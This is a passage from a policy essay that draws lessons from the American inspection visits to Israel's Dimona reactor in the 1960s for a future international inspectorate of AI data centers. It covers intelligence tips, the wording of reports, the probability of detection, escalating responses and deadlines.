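A state that supplies intelligence can hold back a lead that would embarrass a friend, or pass on a weak one to get inspectors into a rival's most sensitive building. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence is more adversarial than other methods and harder for third parties to verify. They suggest that countries without strong agencies could rely on the rivalry between those that have them. The United States and China would each want to catch the other in a violation.

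That is reasonable when the violator is a rival, but less so when it is an ally. Marvin Miller told Kintner that Washington had been uneasy about Israel's program but seemed to have had a sort of gentleman's agreement not to push too hard. Canada and the United States withheld information about Dimona from each other even though they had no quarrel over it.

Refusing intelligence altogether would be worse than using it within limits. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. They advise against having an international body do its own spying, since this would expose its members to a new risk. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on national agencies too, so it should limit how it uses their information. Inspectors could add a room to their route because of a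 tip, but any finding would have to rest on what they saw or measured there, which every member could examine.

The inspectorate could also accept tips from all members and record, before each visit, what each member predicted the inspectors would find. After several years, it would know whose tips had been accurate. A government whose tips had repeatedly turned up nothing would then have less say in where the inspectors went.

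## Judging a clean report and deciding what to do about doubts

No American team at Dimona reported a violation, so officials in Washington had to decide how much it meant that capable people had found nothing. They worked mostly from short summaries, whose conclusions were often firmer than the visits justified.

### The wording of the reports

The 1965 team wrote that it had moved fast and cut discussions short to complete the "minimum requirements for the visit". Its members still agreed that the day gave them "a satisfactory basis for determining the present status of activity" at the site. In the report that Brown forwarded, they acknowledged that their impressions of Dimona's future came from its staff, but they saw support for those impressions in similar statements by Igal Talmi and their escort officer. Both men represented the Israeli government, so their statements showed only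 that the hosts' accounts were consistent.

The 1966 team was more careful. It found no evidence of weapons production "in the facilities which we have seen" and listed its reservations. In its covering letter to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission left out the limit to facilities the team had seen, writing that there was no evidence of weapons work at "the Dimona site". Something similar had happened in 1964. That year's team had not entered some warehouses and other buildings, but according to the Jewish Virtual Library, the commission told American intelligence officials that the team believed it had inspected "all significant facilities".

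Qualifications also disappeared within a single report. The 1966 team noted in its uranium table which batches its members had counted, which they had only observed and which they had not observed. The unobserved batches add up to 11.6 of the 41 tonnes, mostly finished fuel stored in the reactor building. Another 7.8 tonnes was inside the reactor. Yet the team wrote that it was confident it knew where all the uranium was.

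In 1967 the team unanimously found "no discernible evidence from which to conclude or to suspect" a weapons purpose. Its members may not have known what Israeli sources had told the US embassy that February. They still warned that their "comforting" conclusions left a risk, because the fuel in the reactor and the storage pool contained about 11 kilograms of plutonium.

| Visit | Conclusion | What the evidence supported |
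|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Dimona has no facilities for separating plutonium | The team saw none in the buildings it entered |
| 1966 | Nobody has diverted uranium from the site | Israel's records balance, and the team saw or counted just over half of the uranium |
| 1967 | No reprocessing plant exists or is under construction | The team saw none on a one-day tour without sampling, and the Israelis said there was none |

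### Two sets of doubts in 1965

Six days after the 1965 visit, the State Department sent the draft findings to McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser. In the covering memorandum, Benjamin Read (1965), in *Dimona Inspection and Need to Implement Initiative to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation*, warned that Israel might have concealed a decision to build weapons. He gave five reasons:

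- Israel had hidden the reactor from the United States for about two years.
- It had not allowed enough time for a thorough inspection and had arranged no visits to the sites of planned related facilities.
- It had refused to discuss uranium bought abroad.
- It was acquiring French missiles that could carry nuclear warheads.
- Israeli officials had made statements that suggested military planning with nuclear weapons.

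Despite these doubts, Read concluded from the team's findings that Washington could let Israel postpone the next visit until after its November election. He also urged Johnson to seek international inspection of all Israeli nuclear sites, which Israel never accepted. The next team visited Dimona 14 months after the last, although the 1965 team had recommended waiting no more than a year. By then the underground plant was starting to produce plutonium.

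Robert Webber, a physicist and science attaché at the U.S. Embassy in Tel Aviv, asked whether Dimona made sense as a research center. He drafted the embassy's *Current Status of the Dimona Reactor* (1965), which compares the site's cost with that of other Israeli laboratories. Those laboratories had spent between $58,000 and $100,000 per scientist on buildings and equipment. Dimona had cost about $60 million, so even at $100,000 per scientist it should have had 600 scientists. Webber guessed that it had 40, and all of Israel had only about 200 nuclear specialists.

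His guess was probably too low, since the 1966 team heard that Dimona had 150 scientists and engineers. But even 150 implies $400,000 for each, at least four times the usual amount.

Webber considered whether Dimona was a colossal mistake that had some value as a bluff to worry Egypt. He thought a country with so little money was unlikely to waste it on this scale. He also listed nine steps toward building and testing a weapon and found that Israel had completed or nearly completed seven. The other two were a plant to separate plutonium and a test site.

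Even Webber believed that Israel was not yet making weapons. That November he told State Department officials that Dimona made sense only as the basis for a weapons project and that Israel must be working on plutonium separation "somewhere and somehow", but he saw no sign of a separation plant at Dimona. Although he was wrong about the plant, he was right about the site's purpose, and his method is worth copying because most of his evidence did not depend on what Israel chose to show during a tour.

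### How much a clean visit should change

Suppose that officials initially see a 30 percent chance that a host is cheating, and that a visit would expose cheating one time in ten. Assume too that inspectors never mistake an honest host for a cheat. Out of 1,000 such hosts, 300 would be cheating and the visits would expose 30 of them. The other 270 would receive clean reports, along with all 700 honest hosts:

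- Chance of cheating after one clean visit: 270 ÷ (270 + 700) ≈ 28 percent

Three independent checks, each of which catches half of all cheating, would be far more informative. On average, they would miss only an eighth of the 300 cheating hosts, or 37.5:

- After three clean independent checks: 37.5 ÷ (37.5 + 700) ≈ 5 percent
- If all three checks rest on the same story from the host: 150 ÷ (150 + 700) ≈ 18 percent

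The last figure is higher because a false story that gets past one check also gets past the other two, so the three count as one. At a data center, the host's job register, the host's power meter and an interview with the manager could all match the same false declaration. The inspectors' own meter, the chip maker's sales list and a confidential talk with a technician are closer to independent.

Repeated visits have the same weakness. Eight clean, independent visits, each with a 10 percent chance of exposing any cheating, would lower the probability of cheating from 30 percent to about 16 percent. But if the violation was somewhere that no tour would go, such as under a building, the eighth clean visit would add nothing to the first.

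Inspectors can also overstate their chance of detection by leaving out an assumption. At the illustrative site, checking 30 racks has a 95 percent chance of finding the undeclared ones if they are in the halls that the inspectors sample. If the chance of that is only 50 percent, the overall chance of detection is about 48 percent. A clean result would then leave an 18 percent chance of cheating, but a reader who saw only the 95 percent figure would calculate 2 percent.

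False alarms further weaken a clean result. If a check raised an alarm at one in ten honest hosts and one in ten cheating hosts, a pass would not help inspectors tell whether a host was cheating.

Officials can combine suspicious facts in a similar way. Two of Read's five reasons concern limits on the visit and two concern military plans, so it is safer to count the five as three independent facts. If each was twice as likely to arise from a weapons project as from a research center, together they would multiply the odds of a weapons project by eight, from 30:70 to 240:70, which is a probability of about 77 percent. One clean visit with a 10 percent chance of detection would lower that only to about 76 percent. The factor of two is illustrative, but the example shows why a visit with so little chance of detection should not have outweighed the list.

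### Rules for inspection reports

The Dimona reports suggest five rules for an AI inspectorate:

1. List what nobody saw. The team names the rooms, containers and records that it did not examine and limits its conclusion to the rest. Anyone who summarizes the report keeps that limit in the same sentence as the conclusion.
2. Label the source of each fact. The team marks whether it measured something, saw it or heard it from the host, much as the 1966 team did in its uranium table. If members believe a statement that they couldn't check, it still counts as the host's statement.
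3. Give the chance of detection. The team estimates a range for each kind of violation and explains its assumptions. It leaves the overall probability of cheating to governments, which start with different suspicions. After three clean independent checks like those above, a government that started at 10 percent would be at about 1 percent, while one that started at 60 would be at about 16.
4. Record dissent. Members write down their conclusions separately before they discuss them, and the report includes any disagreement. Specialists who follow the site from outside can add comments, as Webber could have done.
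5. Assign someone to argue that the host staged the visit. That person writes the most plausible account of how, and the team identifies which of its observations would rule it out.

The fifth rule would have helped at Dimona. Officials discussed possible concealment before the 1965 visit, but Cohen and Burr note that the draft summary written afterward did not hint at it. Someone assigned to argue for deception could have asked which observations were inconsistent with a plant under one of the buildings. The 1967 team might have answered that Dimona lacked the shielded analytical laboratory such a plant requires, but a hidden plant could have had its own.

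This role can become a formality if everyone knows the team will overrule whoever holds it. One remedy would be to let that person choose a room or record for the next team to check.

### Reassurance for Egypt

Washington wanted the visits to reassure Egypt as well as provide information. President Johnson feared that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, might speed up his own arms program or attack Israel if he believed that it was building a bomb, and a clean report could calm him. A cable from the same collection as Little's memorandum shows that Washington had already used the 40-minute detour of 1962 for this purpose.

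Eshkol preferred to keep Nasser worried. He didn't agree to let Johnson share the results with Nasser until he visited Washington in June 1964, and no record has surfaced that Johnson then did so. Eshkol's reluctance was a clue that Israel might be seeking a bomb, but it was also consistent with a bluff.

Before the 1965 team left, officials told its members that their mission was partly political. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, they were to put the United States in a position to "reassure the Arabs that Israel's nuclear activities are strictly peaceful". So the inspectors knew which answer their government hoped for. There is no evidence that this changed their findings, but it was a poor way to brief them. When Eshkol refused the State Department's stricter terms that month, Washington accepted his.

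By 1967 the visitors were giving their hosts advice on publicity. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, they suggested that inviting foreign scientists who were neither Jewish nor Arab to work at Dimona might support Israel's position that the site was for research. They also asked whether Israel should make the site's research better known. More openness might well have been useful, but inspectors will find it harder to doubt a host's case if they have helped to make it.

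The last team, which visited in July 1969, reported that Israeli restrictions had prevented a "full examination", according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). The American ambassador unsuccessfully asked Prime Minister Golda Meir for another visit. At a meeting in August, the team's members said their government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort" in which they could feel authorized to ask pertinent questions. This record from the time fits poorly with the thorough search that Edwin Kintner described to Cohen and Miller 25 years later.

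*Americans Visit Dimona* points out that the team was right about its government. In September 1969 the State Department advised President Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". Nixon met Meir that month. No record of their conversation is available, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test a weapon or reveal that Israel had one, and that he stopped pressing her. The White House ended the visits in 1970 without telling lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to schedule another visit that June.

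### Deciding on responses in advance

The United States never settled what it would do if Israel refused a request or left a question open. The 1966 team thought Israel might be running its Argentine uranium through the reactor between visits, so it advised its successors to demand "very concrete evidence" if the reactor was still running well below capacity a year later. The reactor was still well below capacity in 1967, but that year's team took the low output as a sign that it was being used for research.

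Baker and colleagues describe five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The table applies them to the illustrative site, assuming the inspectors' meters show 7.5 megawatts more than the declared racks use.

| Response | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The host explains where the power goes | A false explanation may sound reasonable |
| Focused investigation | Inspectors trace every cable and check many more racks | It takes time and money |
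| More intrusive checks | Inspectors see detailed test results instead of a yes or no, and eventually perhaps the code | It may expose secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The host switches off its declared chips while inspectors search | At $2 per chip-hour, 50,000 chips cost $2.4 million a day |
| Partial penalty | The host loses permission to expand the site for a year | It may punish an honest host |

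Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts for the first step, since similar arms control bodies have helped clear up misunderstandings in the past. They suggest partial penalties to deter a host from committing several small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. A pause would prevent further misuse of the declared chips, but any undeclared racks could keep running unless inspectors also cut their power.

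These responses need deadlines. Israel never answered the visitors' questions about the Argentine uranium and faced no consequences. An agreement could give a host 14 days to answer a question, with a focused investigation starting automatically if the host missed the deadline. If the investigation did not resolve the matter within 30 days, more intrusive checks would follow. Agreeing on the deadlines before anyone knows which country they will affect matters more than their exact length.

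Refusals are easier to handle than ambiguous findings, because an agreement can treat a refusal as a violation in itself, as the model clauses on access do. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could also presume that a refusal hides a more serious violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. In 1967 Israel refused to let the team take smears, and the team still found nothing suspicious.

An agreement also has to settle who decides when to move to the next response. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments can less easily dismiss findings as political if they come from a neutral secretariat. Their automatic triggers would start an inspection without an accusation, but governments could still block whatever came after it. An agreement could therefore let the inspectorate order the first three responses, and have a pause take effect unless a large majority of members voted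 against it. Powerful states may reject this rule because it would stop them from protecting an ally. The researchers also expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so members would have to review the technical thresholds about once a year.

### Whether a weak visit is better than none

American officials often had to choose between a poor visit and no visit. In 1963 Acting Secretary of State George Ball told Kennedy that Eshkol's terms were probably the most Washington could get at the time. There was a good case for accepting them, because the teams brought back figures on the reactor, the fuel and the uranium that Washington could not easily have obtained otherwise. Even Webber found the visits informative and wanted more of them, with better access to records.

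The probabilities support this view up to a point. If honest hosts never set off false alarms, a clean visit can only lower the estimated chance of cheating, even if only from 30 percent to 28. A clean visit does harm when officials treat that 28 percent as 5 percent and make a concession in return, as Read did when he accepted a later date for the next visit.

It is unclear whether Washington could have obtained better terms. Cohen and Burr write that a forceful political campaign for thorough inspections might have given Washington a "fighting chance" of discovering the truth, but they also call the failure "practically unavoidable". These claims can both be true if Johnson would never have risked a serious quarrel with Israel over the visits.

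An AI inspectorate that is offered only a guided tour should usually accept, provided it calls the visit a tour, publishes the low chance of detecting a violation, and keeps every other check in place. It should decline if the host demands something in exchange, such as a later inspection date or a public statement that the site complies.
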